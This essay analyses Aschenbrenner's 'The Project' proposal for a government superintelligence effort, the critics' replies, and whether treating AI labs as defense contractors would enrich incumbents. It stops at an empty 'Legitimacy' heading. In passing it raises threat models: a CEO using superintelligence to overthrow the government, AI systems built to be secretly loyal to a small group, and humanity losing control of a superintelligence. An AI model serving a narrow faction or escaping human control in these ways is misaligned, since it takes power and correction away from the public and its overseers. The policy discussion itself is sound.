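# Aschenbrenner's "The Project": AI Labs as Defense Contractors and the Charge That It Would Favor Incumbents

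## What Aschenbrenner proposed in June 2024

The Project is Leopold Aschenbrenner's name for a US government effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the most capable humans. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the effort would begin by 2027 or 2028 and that the leading American AI companies would merge into it. He thought the companies might stay private and work for the Pentagon roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Whether or not his forecast is right, the idea raises the question of whether hiring today's leading AI companies to build superintelligence would give them public money, official standing and protection from rivals.

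Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on its Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than their human supervisors. The company fired him in April 2024 for leaking internal information. He maintains that he had only shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers and was really fired over a memo he wrote about OpenAI's weak security, but OpenAI denies that the memo was the reason (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into...*). In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, and launched an investment firm of the same name.

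Aschenbrenner's firm gives him a financial interest in his forecast. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), called him "not a disinterested party", and Goldman reported that his fund bet on semiconductor, infrastructure and power companies, which would profit from the trillions he expects Congress to spend on chips and electricity. 张 reported in *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉* that the fund also owned a stake in Anthropic in July 2026. Anthropic is a likely member of The Project because it is a frontier lab, one of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Still, he held the view before he had the fund. In a June 2024 interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that when OpenAI fired him, it brought up his talks with outside researchers about AGI becoming a government project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all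 the cognitive work that people can do.

### From capability jumps to a secure site

Aschenbrenner argues in the earlier essays of *Situational Awareness* that AI will keep improving at its recent pace. In the fourth, *IV. The Project*, he takes that as given and asks what the US government will do about it.

Aschenbrenner expected that by 2025 or 2026, AI would earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beat people with doctorates at raw problem solving. By 2027 or 2028, he expected models trained on computing clusters costing $100 billion or more to work as agents and begin to automate software engineering and other cognitive jobs widely. He also expected the first terrifying demonstrations of AI during these years, perhaps an AI that helps a novice make a bioweapon or one that hacks critical systems on its own. He thought the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs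 might cause similar alarm.

In his scenario, scientists, executives and officials then come to agree that AGI is close, and around 2026 or 2027 people in the Pentagon and Congress start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for it. The leading labs "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars. A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location, and a trillion-dollar cluster goes up in record time. He dates all this to "late 26/27/28". He then expects an intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029, in which AI systems take over AI research and greatly speed it up, and superintelligence by 2030. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) found that as of May 2026, before that period began, the labs had not merged and Congress had not appropriated trillions.

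Aschenbrenner expects the government's response to AI to be late, clumsy and very large, and he cites two precedents. In February 2020 almost nobody in authority took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb followed a similar course, more slowly. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb was possible, but officials mostly dismissed him. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding, and an American committee ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

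The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, drew a different lesson from Covid: a government that reacted as late to AGI might find it was no longer in charge. The precedents also give too little support for the forecast. Congress spent enormous sums in 2020 without merging the hospitals or the vaccine makers. The atomic bomb is a better precedent for gathering scientists into one secret program, but no private company was selling an early version of it in 1941, whereas AI companies already have millions of customers.

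### Why he wants the government in charge

Aschenbrenner gives several reasons for the Project, and in the interview he puts the most weight on who would command superintelligence. He argues that it will at first be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that a CEO shouldn't be allowed to control it any more than a company is allowed to keep a nuclear arsenal. He finds it quite plausible that a CEO with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. In a footnote he adds that the CEO wouldn't need the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them by then.

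Aschenbrenner contrasts this with the Constitution, the courts, and generals who refuse illegal orders. He calls the argument Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century defender of long-tested institutions. American checks and balances have lasted more than two hundred years, he argues, while the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". Dubach explains that this refers to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days.

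Patel objected that whatever lets a CEO stage a coup would let a president do it too. Aschenbrenner answered that the US military could already kill every civilian in the country, and that institutions hold it back. That is true of an army of people, who can refuse orders, but for an army of machines he suggested only that developers program AI systems to follow the Constitution, as officers do.

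Aschenbrenner also argues that the project is needed to protect against espionage. Anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, has the model, and he thinks China could easily steal them from the labs. He concedes to Patel that a private company could do far better than the labs were doing, and cites quantitative trading firms, which protect secrets that someone could give away in an hour's phone call. But he argues that withstanding the full force of a state's intelligence service would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, physical protection for the data centers, and work inside a SCIF, a sealed facility where US officials handle classified information. He writes that security alone is "sufficient to necessitate the government project".

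If the project means merging the labs, it's hard to see why security would require it. The government could guard several labs as well as one, though it would cost more. In the interview, Aschenbrenner himself describes something like this as the bare minimum, with intelligence agencies running security for the labs.

Aschenbrenner's better argument for merging the labs is safety. Labs in a commercial race will be tempted to rush, and he thinks the United States may want to "spend some of our lead" over China by taking a few months to make sure the next system is under control. A lab that did this alone would fall behind any American competitors that carried on.

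Aschenbrenner allows that regulation may suit a world where AI develops slowly, but he doubts that a regulator could order all the labs to wait during an intelligence explosion, when the situation would shift every week. He imagines officials looking at ambiguous test results and wondering whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as they receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He told Patel that ordinary safety standards involve years of bureaucracy and expert consensus, while handling an intelligence explosion would be closer to fighting a war. When Patel asked whether the project would also turn into a bureaucracy, Aschenbrenner described the emergency again without answering the question. In the essay, he admits that he isn't confident a government project would be competent.

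His remaining reason is the international situation. He wants an inner circle of democracies to pool their work, as Churchill and Roosevelt did in the Quebec Agreement, which combined their nuclear efforts and barred either country from using the weapons against others without the other's consent. A wider group of countries would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in exchange for not building their own. Someone has to negotiate this arrangement and, he says, enforce it if necessary, which a company can't do.

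### The comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin

Aschenbrenner puts great weight on government control in *Situational Awareness*, but devotes only about a paragraph to the form it would take. He writes that The Project need not be literal nationalization, in which the government would take ownership of the labs and the military would pay their researchers, though he adds that it might be. He expects "a more suave orchestration", in which the labs' relationship with the Department of Defense might resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs, the big cloud computing companies and the government would set up a joint venture, perhaps through defense contracting "or similar", that would in practice be a project of the national security state. The labs' agreement to merge would be about as voluntary as the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

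This conflates two different arrangements. Boeing and Lockheed Martin are prime contractors, private companies that hold main contracts directly with the government and manage the subcontractors. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) recounts that the defense industry had dozens of firms when the Cold War ended and has since shrunk to a "Big Five" that includes these two. A single venture of all the leading labs would go further, to centralization, where the several projects training frontier models are reduced to one. Labs that became contractors but stayed separate would fit better under soft nationalization, in which the government gradually gains more control over companies that remain in private hands. Dubach describes the whole proposal as a nationalization, which is stronger than anything Aschenbrenner commits himself to.

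He was a little more definite in the interview, where he listed several possible forms. The government might nationalize the labs, go into partnership with them, hire them much as it hires defense contractors, or fold them all into a project of its own. When Patel said he would worry about a project directly inside the military, Aschenbrenner asked whether Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, the unit that develops its secret aircraft, is part of the military. "They call the shots," he added. It isn't clear whether "they" means the engineers or the generals, so the remark leaves open who would control the project.

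By the end of that exchange, his preferred model was Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program in which the government made large advance commitments to buy Covid vaccines from private manufacturers. Companies would play the leading role. Patel doubted that merging the companies would speed anything up, because at least three separate teams were training models and there was nobody obvious to decide between them. Aschenbrenner pointed to Google's merger of its two AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind, which was somewhat messy but had a good result. Patel replied that both already belonged to the same company.

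Aschenbrenner said the companies taking part would be "the same companies that would be doing it anyway." They would either contract with the government or be "DPA'd", with all their computing power going to the government. The DPA is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets the president direct private production for national defense. Aschenbrenner passes over the choice quickly, but a company that negotiates a contract is in a very different position from one that receives an order.

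His first footnote notes that private companies help develop components of nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one. By comparison, he writes, his version of The Project is "unprecedentedly privatized, for the WMD reference class" (weapons of mass destruction). This fits poorly with his argument about command. If a lab keeps the weights of a superintelligence on its own machines, it has the finished weapon, and he doesn't say what would stop its chief executive from using it.

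Aschenbrenner cites Boeing's history to reassure readers that the government wouldn't keep superintelligence to itself. During the Second World War, Boeing built the B-29 bomber, which cost more to develop than the atomic bomb. It later built the B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military, then used the technology for the 707, the airliner that opened the jet age. Today Boeing may sell stealth fighters only to the government, but it can develop and sell civilian jets freely. Aschenbrenner expects that once the dangerous period has passed, "the companies involved in the national consortium (and others)" will likewise pursue civilian applications of AI privately.

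The example is less comforting when one considers the incumbents, because the public pays for the hardest part of the development and the firm that did the work takes what it learned into a commercial market. Aschenbrenner doesn't draw this conclusion, and nothing in the essay suggests that he wants to favor anyone. But the passage does support the worry about capture, which is that a public program will come to serve the interests of the companies it pays or oversees. Patel came close to this worry when he asked who would get the technology afterwards, and Aschenbrenner answered, "Google and Microsoft, the AI labs." Patel then asked what everyone outside the project would have left to trade with companies decades ahead of them. Aschenbrenner replied, "I don't know. That'll be rough."

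Two of Aschenbrenner's predictions weaken the charge that The Project would favor incumbents. He thinks the cost of computing clusters will leave only two or three leading developers with or without The Project, so the government would be contracting with companies that already led the market. He also expects companies to keep releasing open models that lag a couple of years behind. But by his own account of what superintelligence can do, a company two years ahead in it would be ahead in almost everything, whereas Boeing's lead was in aircraft.

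### The terms he leaves open

"How all these details shake out is a story for another day," Aschenbrenner writes. Among the missing details are most of those that would decide whether the incumbents gain:

- Who owns the weights. A joint venture suggests shared ownership and an ordinary contract might leave them with the company, while his argument about command requires only that the government control them.
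- What happens to intellectual property. Merging labs would have to show each other their most valuable secrets, and he doesn't say who may use these once the venture ends.
- Who profits. Congress puts in trillions, and he mentions no fee, no cap on earnings and no public share in later sales.
- Who is liable if a system built under the project causes harm.
- How other companies get in. The words "(and others)" are all he offers, and they concern the civilian market afterwards.

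Aschenbrenner names some safeguards. Congress would have to be involved, both to provide the money and to act as a check. He notes that neither Congress nor even the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, and suggests requiring Senate confirmation for key officials of The Project to avoid a repeat. Allied governments with a say in the project would be another check. These safeguards address the misuse of superintelligence by a president or a general, not the bargain between the government and its contractors, although Congress could attach conditions to the trillions it appropriates. Aschenbrenner says scarcely anyone has worked out how to organize the project, and calls this perhaps the most important open question.

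### Forecast or recommendation?

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a prediction that The Project will happen, whether or not anyone likes it. This is hard to reconcile with much of *Situational Awareness*. Just before he first makes that claim, he writes some version of "we will need the government" six times in one paragraph. He titles a section "Why The Project is the only way", argues that an earlier start would be better, and concludes that The Project is "the only sane one" of the available options. He told Patel he had "very mixed feelings", but repeatedly said he saw no alternative.

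Aschenbrenner both predicts that the government will step in and argues that it should. These claims need different evidence, and most of what he offers supports the second. If private labs can't withstand Chinese espionage, the government has a reason to step in. But that is a reason to expect it to do so only if officials see the matter as he does, and he mostly just says he is sure they will.

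The forecast is also loose enough that many outcomes would fit it. Aschenbrenner predicts that the national security state will get heavily involved "in one form or another," and ordinary defense contracts with several competing labs might count. A merger, trillions from Congress and a few hundred researchers at a secure site would be a much clearer break from business as usual. As a forecaster, he can fairly leave the contract terms to others. But when he recommends The Project as the only sane option, he is also recommending some set of terms, and the companies he expects to take part are the ones most likely to help write them.

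## The first replies, 2024 to early 2025: would it happen, and would it be wise?

Maxwell Tabarrok, a blogger on economics and technology, accepted most of Aschenbrenner's premises but not his forecast. In July 2024 he granted that investment in AI would grow enormously, that this would be enough to reach AGI, and that military competition would come to depend on AGI. But he objected that much the same was once true of electricity. It spread quickly, made those who had it far stronger, and is needed for every tank and missile, yet there was never a Manhattan Project for it. The same goes for steel, explosives, computing and the internet. Governments buy these things, and often aren't the largest customer.

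Tabarrok argues that a government can keep a weapon secret without controlling everything that goes into it. A rival with plenty of electricity and jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the right engineers and blueprints. So the government leaves the early stages of production open and guards the last few. Nuclear weapons are an outlier because the government oversees an unusually large share of their supply chain.

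Whether AGI is more like electricity or more like the bomb then depends on how much work remains after a company has trained the model. Tabarrok used Aschenbrenner's own evidence to argue that a lot remains. On a test of real software engineering tasks, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, while Devin, software that adds tools and instructions to a model, solved 14–23%. If a model needs that much added to it, the Pentagon can buy the model on the open market and keep its own tools and data secret, which it already knows how to do.

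That evidence is about the models of 2024, though, and Aschenbrenner's forecast is about later ones, which he expects to slot into a job like a new remote employee. Tabarrok's argument gets weaker as models need less added to them. It also applies only to taking over the industry, not to defense contracts, and he expects armies to be important customers of AI companies.

A commenter on his post replied that AI, unlike electricity, has a choke point, a hard step that a government can deny to its rivals. The commenter said this step is getting the chips and building a cluster, perhaps a $100 billion one, to train the model. The tools around the model are easier, since a few engineers at the commenter's own startup had built good ones in a few months. But a rival who steals the finished weights skips the hard step, so protecting them becomes a matter of national security, as does protecting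 the algorithms that make training cheaper and the researchers who know them. The commenter compared this to enriching uranium, the hard part of making a bomb.

This answers the electricity comparison well, but like Aschenbrenner's own argument from espionage, it doesn't show that the labs need to merge. The commenter more or less agreed, calling some involvement by the security services inevitable but a Manhattan-style nationalization only plausible. Another commenter worried that by the time something alarms officials, enough chips and know-how may have spread that seizing the leading lab would gain them only a year.

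### Soft nationalization

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, expected soft nationalization rather than a single takeover. In 2024 its researchers listed thirteen sets of policy levers, most of them running from mild to drastic. Some examples:

| Area | A mild lever | A drastic lever |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Government advisers join a lab's leadership | The government appoints a lab's executives |
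| Joint work | One-off contracts | A federal agency absorbs the key labs or teams |
| Research | Labs report their largest training runs | A ban on training above a set size |
| Customers | Labs disclose their major customers | A government agency becomes the only distributor |
| Staff | Security clearances | The government assigns researchers to jobs |
| Ownership | A stake of 10–25% | A full buyout |

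They thought officials would resort to full nationalization only if milder measures had failed. American policymakers generally credit private competition for the country's lead in AI and would fear losing that lead. Nationalization would also face enormous practical obstacles. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI work was closely integrated with the rest of their business. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, was worth $3 trillion. Above all, some combination of milder measures would probably give the government the security it wanted at much lower cost.

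The group illustrated this with three invented scenarios. In the middle one, set in 2029, China develops swarms of autonomous drones. The US government responds by putting its own people on the labs' boards, requiring security clearances and making the labs devote substantial resources to military work, but the labs stay in private hands. Even in the most extreme scenario, where an AI technique makes it easy to design bioweapons, the government nationalizes only one biotech startup.

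Convergence Analysis presented its model as an alternative to The Project, which it took to mean nationalizing all frontier research. Aschenbrenner had not committed himself to full nationalization, and the two forecasts overlap. Both cite Lockheed's Skunk Works. Aschenbrenner gave it as an example to Patel, and Convergence lists it as a model for partnerships one step milder than absorbing labs into a federal agency. They disagree mainly about whether the labs would merge.

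The prediction of soft nationalization is also almost as hard to prove wrong as Aschenbrenner's prediction, with its "in one form or another". One commenter objected that contracts and some kinds of oversight hardly count as nationalization, soft or otherwise, and the authors agreed that the term didn't suit many of their milder levers.

### What past inventions can tell us

In 2024 a researcher who publishes as Luise tried to work out how often the US government has controlled important inventions. The study uses Bill Anderson-Samways's list of 27.5 innovations from 1886 to 2023, including the automobile, the computer, the laser and the first synthetic virus. Luise counts the government as having control if it could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying the technology. A joint project with private companies can qualify, and the government needn't own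 all the intellectual property, but regulation alone isn't enough. The counts include fractions because some inventions had several developers. The computer, for instance, counts as one-third government-controlled.

| Innovations | Total | Government-controlled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.71 | 28% |
| During the world wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| In peacetime | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
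| Costing $1 billion or more, scaled to today's economy | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

These differences are in the expected direction, but the samples are tiny. The gap between war and peace is about 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 17, so it could easily be chance.

Contractors completed 1.67 of the 7.71 government-controlled innovations, which is 22% of them and 6% of the 27.5 on the whole list. Government employees completed the other 6.04. This is weak evidence against the Boeing model: the government usually finished the job itself when it was in control, but a standard 95% confidence interval around the 22% runs from roughly 6% to 57%, and even this treats the list as a random sample, which it isn't. Reclassifying a single invention would raise the share to 35%. Luise made these classifications quickly, and some could have gone the other way. People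 on the Manhattan Project count as government employees despite their other affiliations, while the University of Pennsylvania team that built ENIAC, an early computer, under a military contract count as academics.

The study counts the airplane as a private invention because the Wright brothers had no ties to the government, but Aschenbrenner's comparison to Boeing relies on a later period. A commenter pointed out that Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government during the Second World War. Luise acknowledges that the study's list also leaves out the F-35 fighter. The study is therefore some reason to doubt that government control is inevitable, but it provides almost no evidence about how often the government has turned an existing industry into contractors.

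*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports forecasts from a 2025 workshop of six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The organizers asked them to assume that someone in the United States would build, by the end of 2035, an AI that makes AI research ten times faster. On average, they put the chance that a government-led project would build it at 34%, made up of 14% for a consortium of several labs, 9% for a single private contractor, 4% for a government lab, 4% for nationalization partway through, and 3% for legal compulsion.

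The two arrangements closest to Aschenbrenner's, the consortium and the contractor, therefore make up about two-thirds of the 34%. But he was close to certain that The Project would happen, and he expected it by 2028. The workshop's definition was strict, though. The government had to decide when training started and stopped and also receive the finished model, so heavy oversight of private labs wouldn't count.

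The participants were very unsure, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11–61%. The organizers had also given them a different list of 35 American innovations. Weighting its five categories equally produced an estimate of 59%, about twice Luise's 28%, so the historical estimate depends heavily on which inventions are included.

### One project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson thought the case for merging the labs needed much closer examination. Their *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which the research organization Forethought published in December 2024 as a rough note for discussion, compared a single project with several on racing, information security and the concentration of power.

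A merger would reduce racing between American labs. Hadshar and Davidson thought this benefit might be smaller than it looks, because regulation could also restrain the labs and competition sometimes improves safety. For example, rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to guess. Pooling the labs' chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause later. But a single project might be slow and bureaucratic, and China might respond by merging its own labs or even blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its labs to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause. That would seriously weaken Aschenbrenner's best argument for a merger, which was that it would let the United States use some of its lead to work on safety.

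On security, one project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with. But it would be a more tempting target, and China might start attacking it sooner. In the comments, the authors gave the example of three labs with 100 employees each being replaced by a national project with 1,000, which would mean more people who could leak something. They saw no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several labs.

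Forethought worried most that a single project would concentrate power. With several labs, there are outsiders who understand the technology well enough to expose wrongdoing, and each lab has to sell good models to keep up with the others. A single project could keep its best systems to itself. It would also be closer to the government, since there is only one president to deal with, and it might find it easier to build AI systems secretly loyal to a small group. For these reasons, Forethought tentatively opposed a single project but warned readers not to be confident either way.

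Hadshar and Davidson also suggested ways to make a single project safer:

- Let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them.
- Make it disclose its AI capabilities and risk analyses widely.
- Restrict its right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians.
- Confine it to the initial training and safety testing, and leave everything after that to private companies.

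They admitted that a very powerful project might ignore such rules. A monopoly, unlike a company with competitors, doesn't have to offer decent products to survive, so it behaves well only as long as someone can make it. The last proposal seems the most promising, because companies whose business depends on the project's models would have a strong interest in keeping the project out of their market.

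The best objection in the comments was that every additional project adds risk. The commenter imagined an urn of possible AIs, only some of which share human goals. Each project draws one, and a single bad draw could be catastrophic because destroying is easier than protecting. If each draw carries a 5% risk, three independent draws carry about 14%, even if nobody is racing. The same reasoning applies to theft. If spies have a 50% chance of stealing from one well-guarded project but a 33% chance against each of three, they have a 70% chance of stealing from at least one of the three.

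Davidson replied that one good lab might save the others, by finding and sharing a reliable way to control AI or by producing convincing evidence that the usual training methods are dangerous. The commenter doubted that companies would share such valuable secrets. The urn analogy also overstates the difference if the labs all use similar methods, since their failures would then tend to happen together. Still, the objection seems to have had some effect, as Davidson later wrote that two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six. Today's leading companies would be the obvious candidates for those two projects.

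### Whether the forecast invites a race

Gideon Futerman argued in July 2024 that Aschenbrenner was helping to cause what he claimed to predict. Futerman drew on securitization theory, a school of thought in international relations which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and the relevant audience accepts this. Under the theory, governments can then take measures that would normally be ruled out. Futerman thought it matters a great deal whether people see the threat as one to a nation or to all of humanity.

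Futerman relied on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied how the great powers had responded to dangers such as nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. Sears found that when governments treated a common danger as a contest between nations, they usually failed to deal with it. Futerman argued that Aschenbrenner treated AI as such a contest, counting 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity". He thought officials who saw AI this way would be unlikely to slow down even with a comfortable lead, just as the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb program had failed. And if superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, as Aschenbrenner believes, a rival might attack before the United States finished building it.

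The word count is weak evidence, and the use of Sears has a more serious problem. A commenter noticed that the thesis's definition of failure includes failing to deal with the danger, so part of the conclusion is true by definition. Futerman conceded that he had worded the point badly but maintained that the case studies supported him. His warning about the American lead doesn't depend on the definition, and it is the hardest part of his critique to answer. Aschenbrenner wants the government to treat AI as a race until it is winning and then become cautious, but he gives little reason to expect that change.

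It's harder to show that the essays made a race more likely. In November 2024, a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project-like program for AGI, but that doesn't prove Aschenbrenner persuaded it.

Mowshowitz accepted more of the argument. Aschenbrenner reviewed a draft of his critique, and after they discussed it, Mowshowitz found their positions much closer than he had realized. He agreed that security at the labs was terrible. He also stressed that Aschenbrenner wasn't urging America to win a race at any cost. Aschenbrenner thinks a close race would probably end badly for everyone, and wants The Project because he sees no other way to avoid one.

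Aschenbrenner and Mowshowitz disagreed most over how hard it will be to make a superintelligence do what people want. Aschenbrenner treats this as an ordinary engineering problem that a few extra months could help solve. Mowshowitz put the chance that this view is right at about 20%. He thinks the problem is extremely difficult and that humanity must solve it on the first try, in which case the winner of the race might simply be the first to lose control of a superintelligence.

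He was also less willing to give up on a deal with China, and gave at least even odds that a stable agreement was possible in theory. As for the forecast, he thought there was at most a 70% chance that both governments would grasp the situation in time, assuming Aschenbrenner's timeline was roughly right. He warned readers not to take his numbers too seriously, but they show that the disagreement is about how much extra time near the end is worth. A government project that secures this time looks attractive if the time is very valuable, but otherwise the project mostly adds to the danger.

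### Gains to the companies

None of these critics focuses on favoritism toward the leading labs. Tabarrok doesn't discuss it, and Luise mentions it only in passing, noting that contractors often keep intellectual property rights. Convergence Analysis lists a windfall tax and a cap on investors' returns among its levers and asks how to keep power from the military-industrial complex, but it doesn't examine what the labs would gain from government work. Futerman's only remark on the subject is that settling AI policy behind closed doors would make the AGI companies more powerful and less accountable.

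Mowshowitz wrote that Boeing had been "systematically hollowed out and betrayed its mission", and doubted that a similar relationship with the AI labs would really put the government in charge. He was worried about control rather than profit, but a contractor that the government can't control is also in a strong position to bargain.

Hadshar and Davidson came closest to making the charge. They discuss monopoly directly, and the limits they propose on making money and lobbying would restrain a favored company. But they are concerned with whoever runs a single project, whether or not that is one of today's leaders. A commenter added that a single project with no close competitor could charge far more than it costs to run its models, and might pay its researchers less because they would have nowhere else to go.

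Participants in the 2025 workshop mentioned the benefits to contractors more plainly, as reasons a company might volunteer. It would get government funding and perhaps some legal protection, and a safety-minded company would have more say over how fast AI develops. Several participants thought officials would prefer a consortium because they wouldn't want to "pick a winner". A consortium would be fairer among the leading labs, but it wouldn't help a company outside it.

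*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a comparison of ways to govern advanced AI, considers a state-run Manhattan Project very unlikely because of the cost, the legal challenges and the government's lack of capacity. The Defense Production Act wouldn't solve this, since it mainly requires companies to fill government orders before others. The government would therefore need the companies' willing help, which it would most likely get through a partnership that lets them profit from frontier AI.

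## What contractor status would give the companies: money, legitimacy and secrecy

Five months after Aschenbrenner published his essays, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a similar proposal. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security risks of trade with China, and all twelve members approved the report. The report defines AGI as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence.

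The commission asked for two things that would benefit companies directly. One was "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". Congress normally approves money a year at a time, so this authority would let officials promise a company work well into the future. The other was a "DX rating" for AI supplies, the Pentagon's highest priority for orders under the Defense Production Act. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before any others, so a lab in the program might get its chips and generators ahead of a rival outside it.

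The recommendation doesn't specify a sum or mention a merger, ownership of the resulting models or any limit on profits. It refers to companies outside the leading group only as "and others", as Aschenbrenner's essay did. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large Pentagon contracts, but he had only one of the twelve votes.

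One commenter in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), a LessWrong forum discussion, pointed to the clause about funding leading companies. Few critics have gone further and argued that those companies would capture the program.

### The contracts of 2025

The Pentagon did hire leading labs in 2025, but on a far smaller scale. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists a $200 million agreement with OpenAI to develop AI prototypes for both "warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI (2025) described the work more mildly, giving examples such as improving health care for service members and defending against cyberattacks. A month later the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon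 Musk's company xAI to develop AI agents for combat, intelligence and administration. CDAO called its approach "commercial-first", meaning that it wanted to adapt products the companies already sold, and none of the awards paid for building superintelligence.

The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under its agreement with OpenAI, but it committed only $1,999,998 at the start, or 1% of the total. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted the deal, which was due to finish in about a year, with big technology contracts that advertise huge sums and guarantee very little. By March 2026, however, the deal looked rather like those contracts. HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts, still showed total commitments of about $2 million, although the Pentagon had extended the agreement to June 2027 and raised its value by one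 dollar. A public tracker can miss classified work, but nothing in this record suggests that the agreement was an important source of money for OpenAI.

Reuters' *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* (2025) reports that White House guidance favoring a competitive AI market had exempted defense and national security systems. The Pentagon still hired four competing companies and set the same contract ceiling for each, but all four were already among the industry's leaders.

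### Money

A defense contract can protect a company from competition long after it has won the work. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the Pentagon typically awards 50–60% of its contract spending competitively, but only 15–40% of its spending on major weapons and equipment. Once the Pentagon has chosen a system, it often has to buy the upgrades and spare parts from the original maker. It may have no right to show the designs to anyone else, because the rules generally give more rights to whoever paid for the development. The paper calls this "vendor-lock" and warns that relying on commercial technology makes it more likely.

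AI labs fit this description well. They built their models with private money, so an ordinary contract would probably leave the weights with them, and the Pentagon couldn't ask a rival to take over and improve the model. The 2025 agreements were for prototypes, and the Pentagon can follow a successful prototype with a production contract without holding a new competition. On the day it announced OpenAI's award, it also announced such a contract for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, worth up to $96 million, to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners.

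In *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, the commentator Dubach expects the labs to develop as the older defense companies did. He argues that government work appeals to a money-losing company because it lasts for years and doesn't vanish when a competitor releases a better model. He thinks that once a model is part of a classified system, the cost of replacing it is close to prohibitive. His example is Maven, a military AI system, for which he says Palantir's contract grew from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion.

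In 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was already offering the military many of the latest models through shared platforms, including Maven. If soldiers and officials can choose among models on a platform, the company that owns the platform will be harder to replace than the labs that supply the models.

How much any of this matters depends on the size of the contracts. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). The full $200 million would be 0.4% of that, and the $2 million on record is 0.004%. If Congress spent $1 trillion on The Project over five years, which is less than the "trillions" Aschenbrenner expects, it would spend $200 billion a year, or four times OpenAI's revenue. If OpenAI received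 all of it on top of its current sales, the government would supply about 80% of its income. If four labs shared the money equally, OpenAI would get $50 billion a year, and the government would supply about half of its income. Much of this would go straight to chipmakers and power companies, but it would still pay for computing clusters that a rival outside the program would have to finance alone.

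At that scale, the lab would need the government's money to keep going, and the government couldn't easily let its only builder of superintelligence fail. By Dubach's figures, government contracts bring in 92.5% of Lockheed Martin's revenue but only about 5% of OpenAI's. A lab that gets 5% of its revenue from the government can afford to refuse terms it dislikes, as Anthropic did in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

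Defenders of the spending can answer that it would help the rest of the industry too. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) examined whether government research money displaces private research or encourages it. To account for the possibility that governments favor industries that are already doing well, they used swings in national defense research budgets. These swings depend more on wars and elections than on the fortunes of any one industry, and they affect aerospace far more than textiles.

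Moretti and colleagues studied 26 industries in developed countries, as well as individual French companies, and found in a working paper that 10% more government-funded research led to 5–6% more privately funded research. This estimate is for government-funded research in general, though Dubach describes it as the effect of defense research alone. In the American aerospace industry, they estimated that $3.03 billion of defense research in 2002 led to $1.95 billion of additional private research.

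This is good evidence that defense money doesn't simply replace what companies would have spent anyway. It is weaker evidence about favoritism, since in the French data the companies that increased their own research were the ones that had received public money. The estimate also comes from programs much smaller than the hypothetical $200 billion a year. All American defense research cost $78.1 billion in 2016. Moretti and colleagues note that public money can crowd out private research when specialists are scarce, and a crash program in AI would compete with every private lab for the same researchers and chips.

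### Legitimacy

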